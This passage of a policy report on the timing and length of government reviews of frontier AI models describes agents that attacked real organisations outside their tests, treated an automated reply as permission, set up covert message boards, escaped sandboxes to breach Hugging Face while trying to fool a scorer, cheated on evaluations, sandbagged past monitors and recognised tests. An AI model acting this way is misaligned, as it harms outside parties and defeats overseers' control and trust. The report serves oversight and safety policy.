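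Zero Energy partly addresses the objection that earlier ranges were too easy. But no security team responded to the attack, some Windows protections were off, and a mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected internal services from the start. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British organisations by themselves.

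### Agents that acted outside their tests

Realistic tests can affect people outside them. In July 2026, UK AISI compared seven models in 122 runs on two cyber ranges. It switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block hacking, and gave the models open internet access so they could download tools. In ten runs, agents took actions outside the test that targeted real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, counts 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

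In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press for its approval, but a human maintainer refused. UK AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. They found no evidence of real-world harm. No agent had broken out of its sandbox, the sealed environment that separates a test from the institute's other systems.

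The programmer Simon Willison found the behaviour unsurprising, given that the agents had internet access and the classifiers were off. UK AISI accepted that its choices had contributed. The instructions named the networks the agents could attack but, according to OpenAI, did not explain what internet use was allowed. Some runs also had a faulty prompt that made the task look impossible by legitimate means. These settings do not fully explain the behaviour, since the great majority of runs stayed within the test, and some agents broke the rules even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

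Smaller violations are common. In July, UK AISI reported that every model it had tested tried to cheat in its cyber evaluations at least some of the time, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). The institute uses "cheating" to mean taking an out-of-scope or expressly forbidden action to reach the goal. Cheating makes scores harder to interpret because a model that finds a shortcut has not shown the skill the task was meant to measure. Reviewers therefore have to read the transcripts as well as count the successes.

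After the incident, the institute said it would restrict internet access, monitor tests as they ran and check that each task had a legitimate solution. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the institute ran the Zero Energy tests without internet access.

### GPT-6 Astra on a simulated internet

UK AISI tested whether Astra would attack software suppliers outside the scope of its task. It gave the model a difficult hacking challenge, made it appear that someone had left internet access on by accident, and told it that earlier attempts had failed. Other language models generated the responses to everything Astra did, so it could not reach any real system.

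Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra, tested before its public release with its cyber classifiers off, carried out a full supply chain attack in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. OpenAI's system card gives a lower figure for Astra, 60 of 499 runs, or about 12%. The gap may come from different versions of the test or different definitions of an attack.

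When UK AISI stated more explicitly that the internet was out of bounds, the number in the system card fell to 2 of 500. Clearer instructions removed most of the problem, but people who use agents for everyday work may not write instructions as carefully as a tester does.

Astra also often asked for permission before attacking, which neither of the older models did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A human supervisor might have refused, so the result is most relevant to agents that work unattended.

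OpenAI claimed that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, after replaying about 54,000 internal coding tasks and finding 53% fewer serious violations by Astra. This claim and UK AISI's findings can both be true, because a model can improve on average and still be worse in a rare but dangerous case. OpenAI estimated how often a model misbehaves in ordinary work, while UK AISI tested a difficult situation chosen because models had gone wrong in similar ones before.

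In a separate test, the institute found no instance of Astra sabotaging AI safety research without being told to. It cautioned that its evaluations covered only a narrow range of bad behaviour. It also cautioned that tests based on past incidents cannot find kinds of failure that have not yet occurred.

### Evaluation awareness

UK AISI named awareness of the simulation as the main limitation of its Astra results. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may make it behave differently from how it would in real use. Reviewers could underestimate the danger if the model follows the rules because it detects a test. They could also overestimate it, since a model might break rules it would otherwise keep if it concludes that nothing around it is real.

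UK AISI reported in the OpenAI system card that Astra, in its reasoning, often wrote that its environment might be simulated and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. The institute did not know how much this affected the model's actions. If Astra attacked only when it correctly believed that its targets were fake, the test would be much weaker evidence about real situations. But in real incidents, other developers' models had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before taking out-of-scope actions, so a model's belief that nothing is real offers little protection to real targets. UK AISI's account of its July incident also leaves unclear what the agents had understood.

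The system card gives no rate for UK AISI's observation, but percentages are available from Apollo and OpenAI. In Apollo's tests for deception and sabotage, Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. At maximum reasoning effort, Astra's rate was 50.6%. In OpenAI's replay of internal coding tasks, it was 9.6%, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's rate was probably lower there because ordinary coding work looks less like a test than a scenario designed to tempt a model into deception does. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it had found were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment, because Astra showed so much awareness of being evaluated and Apollo had so little time to test it.

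These percentages count only what a model writes down, so they may miss cases where it recognises a test without mentioning it. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. The blogger thezvi argues in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that future Astra models will always recognise tests unless OpenAI changes course, but a rise between two models is not enough evidence for that prediction.

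Tests of ability face a related problem called sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. OpenAI found that Astra could do this when instructed to, in ways that escaped even monitors designed to catch it. This doesn't show that Astra sandbags habitually, but it makes a low score less reassuring than it used to be. UK AISI has tried ten methods of detecting sandbagging in experiments.

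More realistic simulations would help, but small details can reveal that a model is being tested. In April 2026, UK AISI reported that it had placed an open-source agent in a sandbox on its own research platform and tried to hide the agent's location from it. The agent named the institute, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

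## When in a model's development should review happen?

An early review leaves the developer more room to act on a finding, but a late one examines something closer to what the public will use. Government testers have mostly examined models shortly before or after public release. By then the developer may have used the model for weeks, and some dangerous models are never released. In July 2026, agents running on a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

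### Six moments compared

A government could examine a model at any of the six moments in the table below. The harms in each row of the last column add to those in the rows above.

| Moment | What there is to test | What the developer can still change | What a change costs | Harms that have become possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Plans, forecasts, security, and the results of earlier models | Everything, including whether to train the model | Delay, and computing capacity that stands idle | None from this model |
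| During training | Checkpoints, and trends from one checkpoint to the next | Training tasks, data and scoring, or whether to continue | Wasted computing work, and delay to later models | Theft of the weights; agents that act outside their training tasks or tests |
| Before internal deployment | A model that can do real work, often with unfinished safeguards | Who may use it, on which systems, and with what monitoring | Slower research inside the company | More copies and more people with access, so a greater chance of theft |
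| Before limited release | A near-final model and some of its safeguards | Safeguards, the choice of partners, the date | New plans for the company and its partners | Misuse by staff; sabotage by agents in daily use |
| Just before general release | The version that customers will get | Filters, account checks, the date | A missed launch and lost sales | Misuse or leaks by partners |
| After release | The product in real use | Filters and access for a closed model, but very little for published weights | Disruption for customers | Misuse by anyone |

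Before training begins, reviewers have no model to test, but they can ask what the developer plans to build, how it will protect the weights and what it expects the model to be able to do. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) asks developers to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk any of their models has reached. Developers can voluntarily follow this European Union code to show that they meet their safety duties under the EU's AI Act. Such forecasts can be badly wrong, as UK AISI's forecast for its Zero Energy range was.

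During training, the developer can still change the tasks, data and scoring, or abandon the run. Stopping a run wastes the computation already done and delays later models. OpenAI paused some of its training after the Hugging Face attack. It wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its work on security and alignment had come at significant cost and delayed its research.

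The main reason to keep some review for the end of development is to test safeguards. Filters and account checks are part of the finished product, and nobody can measure how hard they are to get round until the developer has built them. The model's underlying abilities and weaknesses in the security around its weights appear earlier. A government worried about theft of the weights, or about agents escaping from a test, therefore has to start its review earlier than one worried about misuse by customers.

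### Late findings and early results

The argument against leaving review until the last weeks before release is that commercial momentum limits what a reviewer can change. By then, a developer may have announced a launch date, signed contracts with customers and briefed journalists. A reviewer who finds a problem at that stage can realistically ask for changes that take days, such as adding a filter or releasing to fewer users at first, but not for a new round of training. Managers also have a reason to interpret ambiguous results in favour of launching.

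This argument rests more on how companies generally behave than on documented cases, and there is a counterexample. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to the model it had released earlier that month, after its own tests showed that the new version was good at lying to users, according to the law firm Fladgate's newsletter, *AI Round-Up* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

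A late finding can therefore stop a release. But OpenAI was already selling GPT-6 Astra, so it probably lost less by cancelling an update than it would have by cancelling a new flagship, and it released the next version in November. OpenAI's own staff had also made the finding. An outside reviewer would have had to persuade managers of something their staff had not told them.

Early results have a different weakness, which is that the model keeps changing. Samwald and colleagues list further post-training, new tools and more computing power at the time of use among the changes that can undermine a safety assessment. A model's behavior also depends on the instructions and software around it. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI measured how readily a model would attack the computers running a hacking test. It found that this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had the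 instructions and supporting software that ChatGPT uses. A reviewer who tested only the model without them would have learned little about how the product behaves.

OpenAI made a similar point in its technical report on an incident in which an internal model broke into the company's own systems. It wrote that Astra, a model of the same family, had different post-training, "where much of a model's behavior is shaped". The company had an interest in drawing that distinction, since Astra's launch was eight days away. But UK AISI's results for two checkpoints of Mythos Preview also suggest that such differences can be considerable.

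Early review is better at identifying dangers than at showing that a release will be safe, because a warning usually stays valid for longer than a clearance. If a half-finished model can already find serious flaws in software, later training and better tools will probably add to that ability, and refusal training will hide it rather than remove it. If the model can't find such flaws, that result may be out of date within weeks. Behaviour is harder to predict than ability, because further training can make a model either more or less inclined to break rules.

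### Repeated review at checkpoints

Reviewers can avoid choosing between early and late testing by testing more than once. The EU code uses this approach, though the developer does the testing. Each company sets "trigger points" for light tests, which can be automatic. These points might depend on elapsed time, the amount of computing used in training, the stage of development or the number of people with access. If the results are worrying, the company broadens its assessment.

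The company must also complete a full assessment before it places the model on the EU market, and repeat it if later changes undermine the conclusions. It can reuse earlier work that still applies, but someone must judge whether the model has changed in a way that matters. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the full process as meant for major deployment decisions, such as a release or a significant update, so the code relies mainly on the light tests during training.

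To repeat its own tests in this way, a government would need continuing access to unfinished models, which it might get by placing evaluators inside the laboratories. It would also need staff to examine many checkpoints that the developer later discards. Light tests reduce the workload, but they can miss abilities that appear only after careful elicitation. A company that chooses its own trigger points can also leave long gaps between them, deliberately or not.

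### Danger before release

In January 2025, METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, challenged the focus on release. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, it argued that a powerful model can harm the public while it is still on the developer's computers. Thieves might steal the weights, employees might misuse the model in secret, and AI agents might pursue goals nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying their own weights to outside computers. METR pointed out that companies test cars, toys and medical devices before sale because the main risk is to the customer. It thought research on dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology was a better comparison for AI, since the rules there require strong security long before anyone uses the results.

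METR also noted that some of these risks are harder to end than others. A developer can stop public misuse by withdrawing the model and staff misuse by ending internal use. But the weights can be stolen for as long as the company keeps them, even if it never trains the model further, so the only way to rule out theft entirely is not to train the model in the first place.

METR considered testing before release necessary but insufficient. It asked developers to test for dangerous abilities at least before widespread internal use, forecast future models' abilities, and strengthen their security and monitoring. It also wanted more disclosure about unreleased models and better protection for whistleblowers. METR was describing possible harms in early 2025, and it cited no incident in which an unreleased model had harmed outsiders.

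*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) reports that companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it.

The American order's 30-day maximum would leave part of such a period uncovered. On the Mythos schedule, Anthropic's staff would have had the model for at least 12 days before the government did, unless the company offered access sooner. The EU code and state laws in California and New York require developers to plan for the risks of internal use and report on them, but these reports give officials only the results of tests that the developer chose, and no access to the model.

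### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The model mainly responsible for the attack was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. Only a few staff used it, for research. GPT-5.6 Sol, running with reduced safeguards, played a smaller part.

The attack grew out of ExploitGym, a set of capture-the-flag tasks in which an agent must exploit a software flaw. OpenAI had turned off its cyber classifiers to measure the models' full ability. The agents worked in separate sandboxes without internet access, but they could all install software from the same internal server.

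According to OpenAI, the trouble began during training, two months before the attack. On 12 May an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note on the server asking other agents for it. Agents in other sandboxes found such notes and added their own, which turned the server into a message board. By 26 May agents had used a flaw in the server to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the leaders responsible for the security response in July did not grasp its significance.

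OpenAI had further chances to intervene. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to agents in an ExploitGym test who were using the server as a message board. On-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents' heavy use crashed the server. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the flaws it knew about and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The next day agents set up another message board and got back onto the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these episodes as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

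Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into Hugging Face. They ran code on dozens of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI detected suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July and connected it to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then examined the agents' messages and reasoning. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were impossible because of errors in the test. They were looking for ways to fool the automated scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer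 worked. Some recognised that the attack was outside their task but took part anyway. OpenAI found that others refused. The attack did not improve the agents' scores, because OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check they were trying to defeat.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. The company set the period they could examine and could remove any information that was not already public. That period did not include the events in training, so the account of what happened in May comes from OpenAI alone. The company had little reason to invent missed warnings, but outsiders have not checked whether its list is complete.

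No review tied to a release, including the one under Order 14409, would have covered this model. A reviewer who looked at the training runs in late May could have found the message board and the internet access, though probably not by measuring how well the model could hack. The evidence was in the server's records and the agents' reasoning. After the attack, OpenAI searched its own data and found that attempts to probe the test environment and communicate without permission had become more frequent during one training run. Repeated tests can reveal a trend like this if they measure the right behaviour.

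OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The company made that estimate knowing what to look for, so the system might do less well against an unfamiliar attack. OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol has access to tools during training or testing. If staff receive one of the most severe alerts and cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false, they should pause the activity.

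The attack also complicates METR's request for earlier testing, because it happened during a test. Reviewers who want to measure an unfinished model's full ability need a secure sandbox from the first day. Government testers face the same problem, as UK AISI's incident that month showed.

The conditions were unusual, since OpenAI had given persistent agents impossible hacking tasks and removed their filters. Ordinary internal use may be considerably safer. But by the end of September, Google, Anthropic and Meta had also confirmed that models had escaped from sandboxes, according to Fladgate. By then, Australia's prime minister had also disclosed that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to a Medicare statistics portal in June.

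### Reviewing the company instead of the release

METR had already tried a form of review that does not depend on a release. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, it assessed the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies let it read the models' raw reasoning and gave it confidential information about how they used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that internal agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. METR thought the agents could not yet make one that would survive determined efforts to remove it, but expected this ability to grow substantially within months.

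The agents that attacked Hugging Face do not quite fit METR's definition, because OpenAI started them itself. But METR had identified the right kind of danger four months before the attack by examining models in use inside companies.

This approach also has gaps. METR finished its assessment before OpenAI began the training runs that produced the model behind the attack, and it did not plan to repeat the assessment until late 2026. Any company could also have withdrawn without publicity, and METR admitted that its need for good working relationships had affected some of its judgements. A government could repeat such a review more often and stop companies from withdrawing quietly, but only if it had the power to insist on access.

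### The EU code's timetable

The EU code combines a notice early in development with a safety report at release. It applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the AI Act's category for the most capable ones. Its main deadlines are:

| What the developer provides | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Notice to the European Commission that a model falls into the category | Under Article 52(1) of the AI Act, two weeks after the model meets the criteria or the developer learns that it will |
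| A framework describing how the company manages serious risks | The company must confirm it within four weeks of the notice and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market, then give the EU's AI Office access within five business days |
| A safety report on the model | By the time the model goes on the market, with a possible extension of up to 15 business days |
| An updated report | Within five business days of a confirmed update, and generally at least every six months for the company's most capable models |
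| An initial report of a serious incident | From two days for disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms |

Developers can send the notice well before release, because they plan a model's training compute in advance and the AI Act presumes that a model belongs in the category if that compute exceeds a set threshold. But officials learn little from the notice about what the model can do. The framework covers the company's general methods and may reach the AI Office only about a week before launch.

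Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers can submit the detailed safety report as late as the day of release. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says developers submit it before release, but the code requires it only "by the time" the model goes on the market. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the full report can follow up to three weeks later, but the developer must promptly send an interim version that explains why it considers the risks acceptable. The code does not require developers to delay the launch while officials read either version.

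The required order is stricter when a developer deliberately changes a released model. The developer must finish the full assessment and the updated report before making the changed version available, although the AI Office may not receive the report until five business days after it is completed.

The code's duties on incidents apply throughout a model's life, including development. A developer must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. A company that learned this on 20 July, as OpenAI did, would have until 25 July to tell the AI Office. The Hugging Face attack had ended twelve days before that. A report at that point cannot prevent the incident, but it could lead officials to look at the company's other models.

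### Covert tests after release

After release, a government can test a model without asking the developer. In spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, covertly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. MeriTalk (2026) reports that they obtained information from all four that could help someone carry out an attack. The GAO dated its report 16 October and published it on 18 November.

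The investigators chose the four services because they were widely used. They randomly assigned two to a scenario involving an explosive device and mass casualties, and the other two to an attack on the electrical grid. All four services at first refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts. The investigators got past these safeguards and obtained usable information from each service in less than 12 hours of testing. They then assembled attack plans and checked what they safely could through research, surveillance and consultations with experts. They judged the plans largely viable, though the success of a real attack would depend on much besides the chatbots' information.

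Tests like these cover the complete product, including the account checks and suspensions that a reviewer with special access might never encounter. The developer cannot prepare for them, choose which version is tested, or refuse them. It can refuse early access, as Anthropic did in September 2026 when UK AISI did not get Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. The EU code also provides for testing after release, but with the developer's cooperation. It asks companies to give independent evaluators free access, including to versions with few safeguards, which an undercover customer could not obtain.

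The GAO's results support only limited conclusions. The office agreed with Anthropic that the tests included too few trials for statistical significance and should not be used to compare the services. The investigators also drew on outside sources and their own experience, which makes it hard to tell how much the chatbots contributed. OpenAI asked where the details in the plans had come from, and the GAO referred it to further information on its methods. The tests do show that all four companies had released products whose safeguards a small team could defeat in less than a day's work.

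By then, anyone else with an account had had the same opportunity, and later repairs cannot erase what they learned. The public also had to wait about half a year for the results, and the products may have changed in that time. Covert tests could not have covered the model behind the Hugging Face attack, because the public could not open accounts to use it.

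## How long does a review need?

Outside testers have usually had between a few days and four weeks with a frontier model before its release. A few days can be enough to find a serious flaw, but is rarely enough to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Adding computers speeds up only part of the work, because people still have to design the tests, read the results and check any fixes.

### How much time testers have had

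The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days (Semafor, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, 2025). Some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023, and one called the change "reckless" (City AM, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*). When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks.

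*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists the testing periods that developers and evaluators had published by April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so individual entries may contain errors. The list omits models with no disclosed testing period. The table gives its main entries.

| Model and release date | Outside tester | Time before release |
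|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Various experts | Recruitment began about seven months before launch |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Various red-teamers | About two and a half months |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Four weeks from first access to release, including three weeks of testing |
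| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI and CAISI | 8 days for UK AISI, one week for CAISI |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI and CAISI | 3 working days for UK AISI, one week for CAISI |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Testing periods did not shrink steadily. METR's four weeks with GPT-5 came after the Financial Times story, and two of METR's shortest testing periods came before it. The figures for GPT-4 are hard to compare with the rest because OpenAI never disclosed how long each expert had access. The clearest decline is in UK AISI's time with Anthropic's Opus models, which fell from eight days to three working days within three months.

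Short notice can prevent a test from happening. Apollo Research received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before launch and a second two days later. Apollo gave no formal assessment, because it expected that developing the necessary experiments would take significant time.

Developers also need time between the end of testing and the launch to act on the results. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, finished its work on GPT-5.5 on 9 April 2026, two weeks before the release, but it had tested two earlier checkpoints.

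Practice since then has varied more widely. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June with unusually good access, including the final checkpoint, a version without safeguards and the model's raw reasoning, but did not state how many days it had. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company spent "multiple weeks" looking for weaknesses in the model's protections before beginning a limited preview on 26 June. It used the preview to continue testing with outside organisations before general release. In September, Anthropic refused to give UK AISI early access to Claude Mythos 5.1, which reportedly caused concern in the British government (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*).

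Under the EU's Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most test methods and serious risks. This suggested minimum is about four calendar weeks, close to the American order's 30-day maximum. Of the models in the table released since September 2024, only GPT-5 had a review of at least 20 business days, and only if METR kept its access until the day of release.

### What a small number of attempts can miss

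Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 10% of attempts. A reviewer who runs ten independent attempts has a 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35%, chance of seeing no successes. More generally, if the chance of success in each attempt is *p*, the chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To have at least a 95% chance of seeing a success, the reviewer needs ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) attempts, rounded up.

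| True success rate | Chance of seeing no success in 10 attempts | Attempts needed for a 95% chance of one success |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 30% | 3% | 9 |
| 10% | 35% | 29 |
| 5% | 60% | 59 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |

Even after ten failures in a row, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%, using the usual 95% confidence level.

Comparing two models takes more attempts than finding one success. UK AISI tested two checkpoints of Mythos Preview on a simulated attack on a company network, which they completed in 3 of 10 and 6 of 10 attempts. The 95% confidence intervals overlap widely, at about 7% to 65% for the first checkpoint and 26% to 88% for the second. If the checkpoints were equally capable, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples. The institute would have needed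 about 42 attempts with each checkpoint for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 30% and 60%.

The newer checkpoint's success on a second network, Cooling Tower, is easier to interpret, because one success proves that a model can do a task. The older checkpoint failed, but it might have succeeded with more attempts.

Rare misbehaviour is harder still to find. Even with clearer instructions, GPT-6 Astra attacked outside targets in 2 of UK AISI's 500 runs. If that 0.4% is the true rate, a reviewer who ran 100 attempts would have a 67% chance of seeing no attacks, and would need about 750 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Even a rate this low matters, because a popular agent could carry out millions of tasks.

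### What takes the time

Attempts like these don't have to take many days. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 per attempt on UK AISI's hardest network. A reviewer with enough computers could run 29 attempts side by side for about $4,900. Developers already work this way on a larger scale. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one Nvidia A100 chip for an automated search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. That work would take about 29 days on a thousand A100s, or about three days on ten thousand.

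The arithmetic above also assumes that the attempts are independent and that the test gives the model a fair chance. If a faulty prompt or a missing tool makes the task impossible, 29 failures tell us no more about the model's ability than one failure does. It takes skilled staff to find such faults and to build a new test when a model has solved all the old ones.

METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a result can depend on reading the transcripts. METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, the length of software task that it could complete half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that described the expected answer. Counting those attempts as failures gave an estimate of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400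 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust. More attempts would have narrowed the intervals but would not have settled how to count the cheating. More time to repair the tasks might have helped.

As models improve, reviewers also rely more on evidence from people. Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to confidently rule out dangerous levels of ability. The model's scores on automated tests had roughly reached the level at which the tests could no longer easily show that it was unable to replace a junior researcher. Anthropic therefore also asked 18 employees who used the model heavily, and none thought it could do that job. In biology, the company ran a trial in which people worked with the model's help. Adding computers would not shorten such a trial much, because the reviewer has to recruit participants,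 wait for them to work and get experts to mark the results.

A review of safeguards should leave time for at least one repair and a second test, even if the first test takes less than a day. UK AISI found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix. But UK AISI could not verify the fix because it was unable to test the final configuration properly.

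Some questions would remain open after a review of any length. METR worried that further training might teach models to hide bad behaviour from the company's monitoring instead of avoiding it. It thought traditional testing before release could not settle this, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. A reviewer with that access for three weeks could judge the matter better than one with an ordinary account for three months.

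A few days are probably enough to rerun established automated tests on a model that works properly with the reviewer's tools. Four weeks is more realistic for a review that includes new tasks, careful elicitation and a second look at the safeguards. Human trials of new abilities may take longer, which is a reason to start them on an earlier checkpoint.

### The cost of delay

Developers worry that a rival will overtake them during a long review. Epoch AI combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks into an index of model capability. From February 2024 to June 2026, 17 models led the index, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. A 30-day delay would take up about 60% of a seven-week lead. The 90 days in the draft order would be more than 1.8 times as long as that lead, so the typical leader would lose its place before the review ended. The 14 days that some industry officials had pushed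 for, according to the lobbying firm BGR, would take up just under 30% of the lead.

These percentages show why companies care about the length of a review, but they don't measure what a company loses from one. A review delays a release only if the model is otherwise ready. Reviewers can work while the company is still building safeguards or trying the model out with customers. OpenAI collected feedback on GPT-5.5 from nearly 200 early-access partners before release, according to its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). A government review during that period might have added no delay. The developer can also keep using the model internally while reviewers test it.

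A model can lose the top place on the index to another model from the same developer, as OpenAI's o1-mini did in 2024 when o1 replaced it after 96 days. Epoch AI counts any increase in the score as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error, and says several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only significant changes. Recent leaders have tended to win by smaller margins than earlier ones, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, so many customers may not notice the difference.

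A delay that applies equally to all the leading companies mostly preserves their order, but it helps companies outside the scheme, including Chinese ones. Mr Trump's complaint about the first draft concerned the lead over China. According to Transformer, DeepSeek said in April 2026 that its V4 model was three to six months behind the leading frontier models. If that was accurate, a 30-day delay would have used up between a sixth and a third of the American lead, and a 90-day delay between half and all of it. This assumes that reviewers delay every American model by the full period, and that the competition depends on the date of public release. Internal access may matter more for military or research uses.

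Delay can also harm the public, because a hospital or bank waiting for a better tool to find flaws in its software stays exposed for longer. The harm is smaller if trusted partners get the model early, but the order's 30 days come before they get access.

### What drug reviewers learned from deadlines

Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies pay fees that fund reviews by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and in return the agency aims to decide within a set time. By 2008 it was promising to decide on 90% of new drugs within ten months, or six months for priority drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. No law required the agency to meet this target. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

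In March 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, with Jerry Avorn and Evan Zucker of Harvard Medical School, published a study of these deadlines in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They examined the timing of approvals for new drugs submitted between 1950 and 2005. Among drugs submitted since January 1993, they then compared the later safety problems of those approved in the two months before a deadline with the problems of those approved at other times.

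Approvals had bunched in the weeks before the deadlines. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later leaving the market for safety reasons, and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a black-box warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label. But such events are rare, so the estimates were very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8.

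The FDA disputed the findings. The trade publication Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?* reported that the agency was preparing a rebuttal, and the journal later published a correction to the study. The original ratios are therefore better evidence of a possible problem than of its size. Drugs also could not be randomly assigned to deadlines. Difficult applications may take longer and so be approved close to the deadline, although the comparison group also included drugs approved after it.

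Dr Carpenter told the Harvard Gazette (2008) that drug safety might improve with a more flexible process and steady growth in the FDA's resources. The same reasoning applies to AI reviewers, though pressure affects them differently. An FDA reviewer under pressure may approve a drug too soon. CAISI and UK AISI don't approve models, so they are more likely to run fewer tests, and officials or journalists may then treat a thin report as reassurance.

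### How a review clock works

The effect of a time limit depends on what starts the clock, what stops it and what happens when time runs out. The table compares the American order with three established procedures.

| Procedure | What starts the clock | What stops or extends it | What happens if it runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a US drug trial | The FDA receives the application, which gives it 30 days | An FDA order called a clinical hold | The trial may begin |
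| Approving a drug for sale in the US | The company submits an application, which the FDA can refuse to accept if it is incomplete | Major new material from the company can extend the target date | The FDA misses its target, and the company still may not sell the drug |
| Completing a large US merger | The companies file the required information, usually starting a 30-day wait | A demand for more information | The companies may merge, but the government can still sue |
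| Sharing a covered frontier model under Order 14409 | The developer gives access, at most 30 days before its planned release to trusted partners | No provision | The developer may go ahead, as it could have done before |

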